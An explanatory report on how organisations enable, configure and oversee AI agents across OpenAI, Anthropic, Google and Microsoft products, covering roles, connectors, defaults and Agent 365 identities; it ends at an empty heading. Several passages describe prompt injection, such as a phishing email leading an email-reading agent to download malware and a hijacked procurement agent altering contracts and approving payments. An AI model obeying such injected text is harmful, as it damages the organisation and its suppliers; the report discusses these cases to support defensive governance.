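# How administrators enable and oversee AI agents in companies, schools and universities, and where their control ends

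## What it means to switch on an AI agent for an organisation

An AI agent is a system that completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools. It is built on a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Most of the tools are ordinary office ones, such as a mailbox, a web browser, a spreadsheet or an accounting system. Since 2025, companies, universities and schools have been able to get agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google through the same kinds of business and education plans that give their members a chatbot. An administrator must then decide who may use the agents and which systems the agents may access. The administrator is a person the organisation authorises to configure the product for its members, often someone in the IT department.

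### One late invoice, handled twice

Suppose a supplier complains that a company has not paid its March invoice. A clerk in the accounts department describes the problem to a chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot advises her to check that the invoice arrived, compare the amount with the order, look up the due date in the accounting system, and then write to the supplier. The clerk does this work herself, so even bad advice changes nothing in the company's accounts until she acts on it.

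Now the clerk gives the whole job to an agent and tells it to sort out the late invoice. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox, opens the matching record in the accounting system, sees that the due date there is a month off, corrects it, and emails the supplier with a payment date. The early steps only read information. The last two change a financial record and make the supplier a promise in the company's name. If the agent picks the wrong record, the clerk may not find out until afterwards.

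The Australian Signals Directorate draws much the same distinction in guidance it wrote with cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Generative AI produces content for people to use or act on, whereas an agent combines a language model with tools, outside data, memory and planning, so it can act through other software without a person stepping in. The agencies add that agents pursue "underspecified objectives". "Sort out the late invoice" is an example, because the clerk didn't specify the record, the mailbox or the wording of the letter, and the agent had to choose them.

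A chatbot that can search the company's files does more than answer from memory, and people disagree about whether to call it an agent. For an administrator, the more useful distinction is probably between a system that can only read and one that can also change things.

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an invoice agent for Business Central, the company's business-management software. The agent monitors a mailbox set aside for invoices, imports every email, extracts the text from each PDF, looks for the matching supplier and drafts the entry. An employee with the role of "agent supervisor" reviews the incoming email, helps when the agent cannot identify the supplier, and can correct the draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. If the agent creates a record for a new supplier, the software blocks that record until a person releases it, because firms usually want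 to confirm a new supplier's bank account by telephone. Some of these steps are compulsory in the preview, but Microsoft intends to make them optional later.

The Payables Agent works out each click from the captions and labels on the screen and from general instructions in plain language, whereas in older office automation a developer writes the sequence of steps beforehand. When the accounting software rejects an entry with an error message, the agent can read the message and try a different input. Microsoft says the steps "aren't hardcoded". The administrator assigns the agent's role and permissions, and the agent chooses its steps within those limits during the task.

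### Who decides what

Four parties have a stake in the clerk's invoice. The provider is the company that makes and runs the AI product. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product under its own authority, acting through its administrator. The user is the clerk. The fourth party is anyone the agent's actions affect, here the supplier. At a university, it might be a student whose record an agent edits.

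The provider trains the model and builds the settings, so an administrator can only set limits that the provider has built controls for. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an administrator could cap spending for a whole organisation or for a role as of 29 April 2026, but OpenAI offered no separate cap for a single agent. The provider also keeps changing the product after the organisation has adopted it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) announce a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in two agent products that customers were already using. Members can select it once the rollout reaches their organisation, if they have permission for both the model and the product.

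The administrator works with what the provider has built. Larger organisations rarely leave this work to one person, and the products let them divide it. In the business and university versions of ChatGPT, only "owners" can manage the general settings, while "admins" can manage members, groups and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Syracuse University's *Requesting a Claude Connector* tells staff and students that the IT department has already switched on Claude's links to Microsoft 365 and Atlassian's project software for everybody, and that it reviews requests for other links before enabling them.

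The user gives the agent its task, and in some products users also build the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that colleagues can share. The employee who builds one picks its tools and can require it to ask before sensitive steps, and other employees can then run it. A testimonial in the announcement, from the software company Rippling, describes a sales consultant who built such an agent without help from engineers. It researches customers, summarises sales calls and posts briefings to the team's chat. Vendors choose their testimonials, so this one doesn't show how often such projects go well, but it does show that a salesperson can end up making decisions that sound like administration.

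The agent is not one of the four parties, but it decides what to do next, which is the choice that matters most to the supplier. The supplier has no say in any of this. He is not a member of the company's system, so he sees neither its settings nor any request to approve the email he is about to receive. What each party legally owes him is a separate question from who did what.

### The parts an administrator works with

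A workspace is the organisation's own area of a product, with its members, data and settings. Microsoft calls much the same thing a "tenant". The administrator's settings govern accounts in the workspace, such as the clerk's work account, but not a personal account she opened at home.

A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in another system, such as mail, files or student records. With most connectors for Claude, Anthropic's AI system, users sign in with their own accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude then inherits each user's permissions, so it cannot open a file that the user cannot open. The exception is a custom connector that uses a shared credential, which gives Claude access to everything that credential can reach. Two people who both have an accounting connector may therefore give an agent quite different levels of access.

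A write action changes something outside the conversation, for example by sending a message or editing a record. Anthropic's course for administrators treats reading as the lower risk, since an agent that writes can change or overwrite information while acting as the member. The course suggests that whoever owns the risk for the data should approve write access. Reading also carries risk, because a page, file or message may contain text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. An invoice agent is exposed to this because it regularly reads mail from strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-reading agent to download malware.

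An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. The owner of a Claude workspace can set each kind of action in a connector to be always allowed, to require approval or to be blocked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes approvals from permissions and grants. A permission is a rule allowing a specific operation, such as editing supplier records. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority for a task, within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation by the user or a reviewer that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. The clerk makes a grant when she hands over the invoice, and she gives an approval if she clicks to let the email go. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide when the agent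 must ask for approval.

An audit log records who or what did what, and when, for later review. OpenAI says the logged events for ChatGPT's shared agents include the start, completion and failure of each run, calls to connectors, changes to the agent, and whatever the agent reads from or writes to its memory. The company could use such a log to reconstruct how the wrong due date got into its books, but the log would not have prevented the error.

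### How agents reached organisations

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic added Claude Code, an agent that writes software from a developer's command line, to its plans for teams and large organisations. *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* (2025) announced settings that administrators could enforce for every user, including which tools the agent may use and which files it may open. The same release let compliance staff at larger customers pull usage data and content into their own monitoring systems.

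Google moved more slowly, starting with an AI assistant in its Chrome browser. On 18 September 2025, Google's *Gemini in Chrome will soon be generally available* (2025) informed administrators that they could allow or block the assistant before it reached their users. The rollout began in early October. According to Google's *Use the Gemini in Chrome AI browsing assistant, now generally available* (2025), the feature was on by default for adults in the United States working in English, unless an administrator had already disabled it. At that stage it read up to ten open tabs and answered questions about them, so it was an assistant rather than an agent.

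Google added the ability to act half a year later. On 22 April 2026, Still and Berschadski (2026) announced in *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms* that "auto browse", which works through multi-step tasks on websites, was available to eligible business users in the United States if an administrator turned it on. Google designed it to stop for the user's confirmation, or to hand the step over, at points such as making a purchase or sending an email. However, Google's undated help page for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, has a note that auto browse is not currently available for managed users. The note may be older than the announcement, so an administrator would have to check her own console to see whether the feature is available.

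On 18 November 2025, between Google's two steps, Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365, a system for keeping track of an organisation's agents, including those from other companies.

OpenAI launched its shared workspace agents on 22 April 2026, the same day as Google's auto browse. They began as a preview for business, university and teacher plans and are now generally available for businesses and universities. The agents run on OpenAI's servers, so they can keep working while users are away, and builders can set them to run on a schedule. OpenAI's accounting team uses one to prepare parts of the monthly close, from journal entries to reconciliations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it acts across a person's apps and files and can work on a project for hours.

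Over these eleven months, the products required less and less involvement from their users. A developer at a command line can watch the agent work, but a scheduled agent that reconciles accounts overnight runs with nobody watching. Control over it therefore depends more on what the administrator and the builder decided beforehand.

### Authorising first, choosing later

In the invoice example, the administrator allows the accounts team's agent in January to read the mailbox, edit supplier records and send email. In April the clerk asks it to sort out the late invoice. Nobody ever decided that the agent should change this due date or write to this supplier. The administrator's January permission covered both actions, and it would also have covered them on the wrong supplier's record.

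*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "front-loaded authorisation" for approving a broad tool or account before the work begins. It rates this as weaker than the familiar screen where a person lets one app use her account with another, because nobody knows when approval is given which tool calls the agent will make, or in what order. The large cloud platforms can already restrict which tools an agent may use, but they do not determine whether a particular call is appropriate for the task and the user it is made for.

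*Overlaying Governance* (2026) judges it infeasible for an administrator to write out everything an agent may do, because agents can trigger a wide range of actions and combine them while they run. With twelve permitted actions, a six-step task has 12⁶ possible sequences, nearly three million, before counting the different records each step might touch or the different words an email might contain. Most of those sequences are senseless, but nobody can sort the sensible ones from the harmful ones before the task exists.

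Checking permissions at every action, instead of only at the start, helps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, which staff reviewed only when they first deployed the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. Repeated checks would give the company a chance to notice that circumstances had changed. But checking an ordinary permission only establishes whether an agent may edit supplier records, and the invoice agent would pass that check every time.

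Whether an agent should edit a particular record depends on what the clerk using it meant. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) distinguishes permissions, which are a mechanism in the system, from "intent alignment", the aim that an agent's actions follow the user's goals and values. An agent can stay within its permissions and still misread the clerk. It can also understand her perfectly when she wants something the company forbids, such as paying a supplier without the second signature, and its permissions must then block the action.

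An administrator who switches on an AI agent authorises a range of actions in advance, and the agent later chooses among them for tasks the administrator has never seen. How far administrators can govern agents depends on how closely permissions can limit an agent to the actions its purpose requires, whether users assess an action before clicking "allow", and whether anyone can see what the agent is doing and stop it before it, for example, sends an email. If an employee brings in an agent without asking, the administrator has not authorised any of its actions.

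## How the settings decide who may use an agent and what it may do

The accounts agent can email a supplier only if every layer of settings allows it. The administrator chooses some of these settings, a colleague who runs the mail system may choose others, and the employee who built the agent chooses the rest. Within a single layer, a person often holds several roles whose settings conflict, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google resolve these conflicts differently.

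### From the product switch to the connected system

The broadest setting turns a whole product on or off. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can work on an employee's own computer or on Anthropic's servers, where a task continues after the employee closes her laptop. An organisation's owner has one switch for the product and another for work on the servers. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a similar division for ChatGPT Work. A member who has "Work Local" without "Work Cloud" can run tasks on her own machine but cannot start one in the cloud.

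The next setting is role-based access control, which assigns features to roles, and roles to people or groups. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* covers the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions. At a university, for example, an owner can create a role called "Research staff", choose its features and assign it to a group, which the university can import from its own directory. Only owners can create and assign these roles, but in ChatGPT Enterprise they can let a group's manager edit a role the group holds. If other groups share that role, the edit changes their access too. A role cannot give members features that their seats don't include. For example, someone whose seat covers only Codex, OpenAI's agent for code and files, cannot get access to ChatGPT through a role.

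Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* describes a similar arrangement, but custom roles apply only to members whose basic role is "Custom". If an administrator writes a strict role for the accounts department but leaves its staff with the basic role "User", the strict role does not apply to them. Anthropic also warns that anyone with permission to manage identity and access can edit their own role to expand their access.

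A person who may use the agent still needs connectors, which OpenAI calls apps. OpenAI packages apps with written instructions for particular tasks into "plugins". According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, installing a plugin and using the app inside it require separate permissions, so a member may have a mail plugin installed but be unable to use it to open her mail.

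For some connectors, the administrator can also restrict which content is available. In Google Drive she can block whole shared drives, but not individual folders or files. In Outlook she can exclude messages with sensitivity labels she chooses, although the control does not check labels inside attachments. She can also list the email domains whose accounts members may connect. If she leaves that list empty, members can connect accounts from any domain, whereas an empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive.

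ChatGPT Enterprise customers can also ask OpenAI to block employees from connecting their company mailboxes to their personal ChatGPT accounts. The company must have verified its email domain for the block to work. The restriction covers only certain apps, and connections made before OpenAI switched it on stay in place.

An administrator can allow or block individual actions within a connector. Anthropic announced such controls for its connectors in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, giving the example of allowing an agent to read but not write. OpenAI offers separate choices for read and write actions, and lets the administrator choose whether to enable all new actions automatically, only new read actions, or none. If the administrator chooses none, actions that were already enabled stay enabled. Some apps have no controls for individual actions, so the administrator can only allow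 or block the whole app.

Permission to send email doesn't limit who may receive it. An administrator can add that limit by restricting the parameters, the details an agent fills in when it requests an action. As of 29 April 2026, OpenAI let administrators set such limits for the whole workspace and let builders set them for a single agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder describes the limit in ordinary language, the software turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule before saving it. With such a rule, the accounts agent could email only addresses at the supplier's domain, or read only one named document.

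These limits apply to the agent's requests, not to what those requests return. In OpenAI's example, an agent that may not search a mailbox for the word "confidential" can still retrieve a message containing that word through a permitted search for something else.

The final check happens in the connected system, where an agent working through the clerk's account has only her permissions. Someone other than the ChatGPT administrator may control that system. Some actions in Outlook and SharePoint need permissions that an administrator of Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-in, must grant for the whole organisation. On Microsoft's confirmation screen, the Entra administrator must accept all the requested permissions or cancel the request. Accepting them does not turn on any actions in ChatGPT, so the ChatGPT administrator must do that separately.

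Any single layer can block an action, so it is easier to forbid an action than to permit it. When Claude refuses a tool, the member sees the same message whichever layer was responsible, so an administrator has to compare the organisation's policy with the member's roles to find the cause.

### When a person's roles disagree

Suppose a doctoral student also works for her university as a research assistant, and so holds two roles there, "All students" and "Research staff". ChatGPT's agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out a task online instead of only answering, is Off for "All students" and On for "Research staff".

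Most permissions in OpenAI's ordinary roles can be set to On, Default or Off. On grants the feature, Default grants it only if the workspace setting is On, and Off does not grant it. A member gets the feature if at least one of her roles grants it, no matter how many others are set to Off. The research assistant can therefore use agent mode even though her "All students" role sets it to Off.

Now the university also gives her a Lockdown Mode role, perhaps because she handles interviews with patients. This security setting restricts features that can send data out over the network, and OpenAI evaluates it separately from ordinary roles. She loses agent mode even though "Research staff" still has it set to On. To restore it, a workspace owner must remove her from the Lockdown Mode role.

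Next, suppose the university removes that role and changes both ordinary roles to Off, while the workspace baseline stays On. She still cannot use agent mode, because the baseline applies only to members who have a role set to Default, and she has none. If the library later adds her to a group whose role is set to Default, she regains access to agent mode, even though the library did not intend this.

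| "All students" | "Research staff" | Additional role | Workspace baseline | Can she use agent mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | None | On or Off | Yes |
| Off | On | Lockdown Mode | On or Off | No |
| Off | Off | None | On | No |
| Off | Off | Library role with Default | On | Yes |
| Off | Off | Library role with Default | Off | No |

A user can access a feature if at least one of their roles allows it, Lockdown Mode is off, and both the plan and the user's seat include the feature.

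An administrator therefore cannot use an ordinary role to take a feature away from someone. To keep agent mode from students who also work as researchers, the university would have to remove it from "Research staff" altogether or split that group in two. The rule works best for an organisation that starts with few features and adds more. OpenAI recommends roughly this in its workspace setup guide, with the default role for what most members should have and custom roles for specialised access. Exceptions are awkward for an organisation that starts with everything on, because each one fails for anyone who also holds a role that allows the feature.

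Finding out what a particular person may do can also be laborious. OpenAI provides a test that shows which language models a member can use and which settings determine this. For other features, it advises administrators to review the member's seat, plan, baseline and all roles, including those held through groups. Anthropic has a screen that lists a member's capabilities and connectors and the role that grants each one, but only if the member's basic role is "Custom".

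### What Lockdown Mode restricts

OpenAI built Lockdown Mode against prompt injection attacks that send private data to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, as of 3 December 2026, the mode is meant to prevent this by limiting outbound network requests. It disables agent mode and deep research, a feature for longer research tasks. It also replaces live browsing with stored copies of pages and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse. A file that the user uploads can still contain hidden instructions that make the answer wrong.

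OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls Lockdown Mode "deterministic". Its restrictions hold whether or not the model recognises an attack, which is an advantage over a safeguard that depends on the model's judgement.

In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the mode does not automatically disable connectors; the app and role settings still control those. OpenAI advises administrators to keep only trusted apps, and to leave a write action off unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see its result. For example, an agent could leak data by saving a file in a folder that outsiders can open. A read-only connector is less useful for getting data out, but it can give the agent private data that could then leak another way.

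Lockdown Mode also does not affect network access in Codex. OpenAI's list of features that Lockdown Mode disables includes agent mode but not workspace agents, which OpenAI has described as "Codex-powered", so Lockdown Mode may not stop them. An administrator can block workspace agents by withholding the separate permission to use them.

On Business accounts that customers set up themselves, each user turns on Lockdown Mode in their own settings and can turn it off for a single chat, so an administrator cannot count on it being on.

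### Ceilings at Anthropic, exceptions at Google

Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives a member the most generous setting among her roles. For connectors, however, Claude then compares that setting with the organisation's policy on each tool and applies the stricter of the two.

Suppose a company requires approval whenever Claude edits a record in the accounting system. That requirement still applies to a clerk whose role is set to "always allow." If all of her roles block the tool, she cannot use it at all, even though the company's policy would permit it with approval. From strictest to loosest, the settings are "blocked," "needs approval" and "always allow." The clerk's limit is the company's policy or the loosest setting among her roles, whichever is stricter. She can choose a stricter setting for herself but not a looser one.

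Likewise, if the owner switches off a whole feature such as Cowork for the organisation, no custom role can bring it back. In ChatGPT, by contrast, the workspace setting is a baseline for ordinary role permissions, and a role with the permission set to On grants the feature even where the baseline is Off.

This difference could easily mislead an administrator who runs both products. To reserve an agent for the accounts team in ChatGPT, she leaves the baseline Off and gives the team a role with the agent set to On. If she did the same in Claude, nobody would have the agent, including the accounts team. In Claude, she has to switch the product on for the organisation, put everyone on custom roles, and grant it only in the accounts team's role.

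Google uses another rule for Gemini Enterprise, its product for agents that can work with a company's data. According to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, as it stood on 6 September 2026, the administrator chooses a general setting for agents and can also list particular agents with their own settings, which override the general one. The administrator can therefore block agents in general and still allow, for example, the one that answers questions about travel expenses. Under Anthropic's rule for connectors, the general block would apply to that agent too. In Chrome, Google also gives the more specific setting priority, so a setting for a group overrides the setting for an organisational unit, which is often a department.

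Other settings limit the effect of Google's agent setting. If the whole Gemini Enterprise service is off, the agent setting does nothing. If the administrator allows agents but turns off access to the organisation's mail and documents, people can use the agents, but the agents cannot read that data. If the administrator blocks agents but leaves data access on, other Gemini Enterprise features can still read the data. An administrator who mainly wants to protect the data therefore needs to turn off data access.

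Each approach has a drawback. A ceiling stops a carelessly configured role from exceeding the organisation's policy, but the policy must then be loose enough for the team that needs the most access. Google's exceptions let an administrator combine a strict general rule with a few approved agents, but she can no longer tell from the general setting which agents are running. OpenAI's additive roles make access easy to extend but hard to remove, so mistakes will probably tend towards too much access.

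### What happens if no administrator acts

Until an administrator chooses a setting, the provider's default applies, and the provider can change it. In July 2026, OpenAI still had apps off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. By early September, it was turning on a selected set of apps in new workspaces, and it was still doing so on 30 November. Other new apps are generally off by default. The change did not affect existing workspaces or Healthcare workspaces. Two universities whose administrators never opened the settings could therefore have different apps available because one joined in June and the other in October.

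Google's assistant in Chrome was on by default at its launch and still was in March 2026. That month, Google (2026) listed it as available on all plans for Google Workspace, the company's package of mail, documents and other office software.

The table shows several defaults with the date of the provider's page. HIPAA is the United States law on the privacy of health information.

| Feature | State before an administrator changes it | Provider and date |
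|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | On, but off in organisations that have enabled HIPAA | Anthropic, 27 November 2026 |
| Cowork in the cloud | On for Team plans, off for Enterprise plans | Anthropic, 27 November 2026 |
| Browser built into Cowork | On, but off in organisations that have enabled HIPAA | Anthropic, 27 November 2026 |
| Claude Code's "dynamic workflows", which can run for hours | On for the organisation, but members on custom roles need a role that grants them | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
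| ChatGPT apps, Enterprise and Edu | A selected set on in new workspaces, other new apps generally off | OpenAI, 30 November 2026 |
| ChatGPT apps, Business | On | OpenAI, 30 November 2026 |
| Workspace agents, ChatGPT Enterprise | Off at launch | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 |
| ChatGPT tasks that start when an event occurs, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Off | OpenAI, 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini Enterprise agents | On, and agents can request access to any Google Workspace data | Google, 6 September 2026 |
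| Gemini in Chrome, the assistant | On | Google, 13 March 2026 |

When an agent is on by default, an organisation can deploy it without anyone there having decided to. A firm that bought Claude so that its staff could ask questions also has Cowork, unless an owner turns it off. If the agent is off by default, staff can't use it until someone turns it on. That is safer for the firm's records, but staff may miss out on a useful tool, and some may turn to personal accounts.

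The defaults are looser on some plans for smaller customers. Cowork in the cloud is on by default for Team and off for Enterprise, and ChatGPT's apps are on for Business but mostly off for Enterprise. Providers may expect large customers' security departments to want to review a feature first. But small firms are less likely to employ a full-time administrator, so they are probably also less likely to review the looser defaults they are given.

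Existing roles can also gain permissions when new features launch. At Anthropic, a role with "All capabilities" gains every new capability at launch, including those still in beta. One recent capability, "Computer access", lets Claude use the files, apps and browser on a member's computer when the request comes from her phone or a scheduled task. Where an organisation already had the feature on, Anthropic turned the capability on in existing custom roles that included products such as Chat or Cowork, so that nobody's access would change. An administrator may therefore find that a role she created includes a permission she never selected. OpenAI's setup guide advises administrators to review their settings regularly as new features appear.

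### What the employee who builds an agent decides

With OpenAI's workspace agents, the employee who builds an agent makes some of these decisions. An administrator can give a role separate permissions to use agents, build them, publish them in the workspace's directory, and publish them with connections that belong to the agent. The builder chooses the agent's tools, sets limits on its parameters, and decides which write actions need approval. The workspace-wide approval setting for apps applies to ordinary ChatGPT conversations but not to workspace agents.

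The most consequential choice is probably whose account the agent uses. With what OpenAI calls an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in to the connected system with their own account. With an agent-owned account, the agent has a shared connection, and the people who run it do not sign in.

Suppose the head of accounts builds the invoice agent. Her account can change suppliers' bank details, but the clerk's account can only view them. With an end-user connection, the clerk's request to change a bank account fails because the accounting system checks the clerk's permissions. If the head of accounts has connected the agent through her own account and shared that connection, the system checks the permissions of the head of accounts instead, so the clerk's request can succeed even though every setting has worked as designed.

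OpenAI warns that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or take actions as its creator. It recommends using a service account that belongs to no individual and has only the access the agent needs. The clerk would still be acting through access that is not hers, but the organisation would have decided how much access that is, rather than letting it depend on what the head of accounts has.

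An agent that works in Slack, the workplace chat program, must use shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. As a result, people's own permissions in the connected systems do not limit what they can ask the agent to do in Slack. The builder can set the agent to respond to every message in a channel or only when someone mentions it by name. If the builder uses a personal account for the connection anyway, OpenAI suggests limiting what the connection can do and using a trusted channel that contains only company employees.

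More people can also become able to run an agent without its owner doing anything. An owner can share an agent with a group, such as everyone in customer support, while an administrator controls who belongs to the group. A new member gets every agent that colleagues have shared with the group. Someone who has access through several routes gets the highest level among them, much as with OpenAI's ordinary roles. Members with permission to edit can change the instructions and publish a new version, but only the owner can delete the agent or change its visibility across the workspace.

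An administrator can refuse permission to publish agents with agent-owned connections, and OpenAI advises granting it only to people who understand the risk. But the permission belongs to a role and covers every agent that people in that role publish. The administrator still controls which apps and actions are available in the workspace, and any parameter limits that apply to everyone. Within those limits the builder decides, and she may know the accounts process very well without having thought about who else will use her access.

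### Whether auto browse is available to managed Chrome users

Google's publications conflict on whether organisations can use auto browse. According to the *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), as of 31 March 2026 Google had released it only to some users outside organisations and promised administrators a policy for it at launch. On 22 April, Still and Berschadski announced the launch, but on 25 May Google's help page continued to exclude managed users, meaning people whose accounts or browsers an organisation administers.

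Google may have neglected to update the note, or the release may have moved more slowly than the announcement implied. On 27 August, Lynda (2026), a community manager on the Android Enterprise forum, wrote in *AI powered workflows from OS to browser* that auto browse would refuse to take administrative actions in Google's Admin console. This is only weak evidence that the feature has been released. The refusal would matter mainly if people with access to that console could use auto browse, but the answer does not establish who can. Eligible organisations in the United States can probably turn auto browse on by now, but only a check with a test account would confirm this.

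The GeminiActOnWebSettings policy controls auto browse as a whole, and two other policies list the web addresses where an administrator allows or blocks it. An administrator can use these lists to keep auto browse off the payroll site, for example. The lists do part of what connector settings do for other agents, because auto browse works in the user's own tabs and, with the user's permission, can sign in to sites with saved passwords. They are less precise than a connector's settings because they control access by address, rather than separately for reading and writing.

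Gemini in Chrome also works only when both the Gemini app setting and a Chrome policy called GeminiSettings are on. Changes to Chrome's settings usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, so an administrator who wants to block auto browse should set the policy before the feature reaches her users.

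## The case for governing agents as organisations govern staff accounts

A company that uses ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini must maintain three sets of settings, each with its own way of resolving conflicts. Microsoft argues that the company would do better to govern its agents through the system it already uses for staff accounts. When Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025, it advised companies to "manage agents the way you manage people", with the same infrastructure. For staff, the IT department creates an account for each new employee, gives it the access the job needs and records who the employee's manager is. It reviews that access from time to time and closes the account when the employee leaves.

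The argument is strongest for problems that agents share with staff accounts. An agent may have more access than it needs, have no assigned owner, or keep running after its project has ended. IT departments have dealt with these problems in people's accounts for decades. If the invoice agent has an account in the company's directory, an administrator can disable that account and cut the agent off from every system that checks the account, whichever vendor's model the agent runs on.

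The number of agents is another reason to use the systems that already manage staff accounts in bulk. Microsoft announced in November 2026 that Agent 365 held more than 50 million agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). Nobody could manage that many one at a time. But if Microsoft counts them as it does in a customer's own list, the figure includes ready-made agents from Microsoft and its partners, so it is a poor guide to how many do useful work.

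Other providers are building similar systems. *The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane* (Sure, 2026) lists identity services for agents from Amazon and Google, and an IBM product that maps a company's AI systems to its policies and risks.

### What Agent 365 consists of

Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026. At launch, Microsoft charged $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, and also sold the product as part of a larger bundle, Microsoft 365 E7. Agent 365 mostly connects products that large customers already have. Entra manages accounts, Purview protects data, Defender looks for attacks, and administrators see the results in the Microsoft 365 admin centre.

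The agent's account is a Microsoft Entra Agent ID. According to Microsoft's overview of agent governance, before these IDs were introduced, an agent relied on tools that each had their own identity in the systems they used. Now the agent has its own identity, created from a template called a blueprint. One blueprint can produce several identities with different access, so a company could give the invoice agents in its Leeds and Lyon offices separate identities and prevent each from opening the other's mailbox.

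Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between a sponsor and an owner. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should continue. The owner looks after its configuration and credentials. An agent identity must have a sponsor from creation, but an owner is optional, according to Microsoft's documentation for its cloud service in China. An agent can also have a manager, who is its superior in the organisation chart.

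| Role | Usually | Compulsory? | Powers over the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A team lead or business manager | Yes | Disable it, delete it recoverably, change its sponsors, request access for it |
| Owner | A developer or IT specialist | No | Change its settings and credentials, disable or re-enable it, restore it, delete it permanently |
| Manager | The agent's superior in the organisation chart | No | Request access for the agent's user account, but not change or delete the agent |

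A sponsor cannot turn an agent back on, according to a correction of 4 September 2026 in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) by Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's own pages have been inconsistent on this. So the sponsor who answers for the invoice agent can stop it but cannot repair it, and if she stops it by mistake, she needs an owner or an administrator to turn it back on.

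An agent registry is a central list of an organisation's agents, with their owners, access and status. Microsoft's version flags agents that have no owner, carry a serious security risk or produce errors. According to Microsoft's guide to the admin centre, several administrative roles can view these warnings, but only an AI Administrator or a Global Administrator can approve a new agent or assign an owner. The registry shows employees' unpublished agents only if they come from Copilot Studio, one of Microsoft's tools for building agents.

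The registry can also list agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds. This feature was in preview at the May launch, and Microsoft said administrators would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete those agents from the registry. An administrator could therefore see an agent in the list but still have to go to Amazon's console to turn it off. Unregistered agents are a harder problem, and Microsoft relies on separate tools to find them.

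The last component is the access policy. It should follow the rule of least privilege, which gives an account only the access its task needs. Administrators can apply a template of security rules when they approve an agent, and can add rules that automatically block risky agents.

### One agent from request to retirement

Suppose the head of accounts builds the invoice agent in Copilot Studio. Since July 2026, every new agent there must have an Entra Agent ID from its creation, according to Simform, a consultancy that builds agents on Microsoft's cloud. She becomes the agent's sponsor unless she names somebody else. When she asks to publish it, her request appears in the admin centre, and an AI Administrator approves or refuses it.

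Even an abandoned draft agent keeps its identity until someone deletes it. Each identity counts towards the same directory limit as the company's users and devices, which Simform puts at 50,000 entries by default and 300,000 for a company that has verified its web domain. Copilot Studio can no longer create agents when the directory is near that limit.

The agent now has an account with little access. The head of accounts requests an access package for it, a bundle of permissions with rules on who may ask, who must approve and when the access ends. If the package lasts six months, she gets a notice as the end date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If she does nothing, perhaps because she has forgotten about the agent, it loses the access. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* points out that permissions an administrator grants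 directly have no expiry date.

However, Microsoft's access packages cannot give an agent roles in individual applications, SharePoint sites or SAP, the business software in which many large companies keep their accounts. If this company uses SAP, an administrator must grant the invoice agent's most sensitive permission some other way, and may have to remember to remove it.

An identity is also useful only where a system checks it. Entra's Conditional Access rules allow or block an account's request for access depending on the circumstances. Simform reports that, for Copilot Studio agents, these rules apply only when the agent runs in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. The same agent on a company's website would be subject to other controls. Simform sells help with such problems, but its claim is specific enough for an administrator to test.

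Once the agent is running, Microsoft offers two further checks, both in preview. The first is a periodic reconfirmation that the agent is still needed. The second is an inactivity policy, which an administrator has to turn on. It notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, which relies on AI-written summaries. The policy suits an agent that processes invoices every week, but one that prepares the annual accounts would be idle for most of the year, and someone would have to re-enable it each time.

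When the company replaces the invoice agent, the sponsor disables and then deletes the old agent. At first, an owner can restore its identity if another process turns out to have depended on it. The owner can later delete the identity permanently.

Some agents are harder to retire individually. Microsoft says that unpublished agents in the same project share one identity in Foundry, its platform for developers. Disabling that identity to stop one agent would presumably stop the others too.

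### When the sponsor leaves

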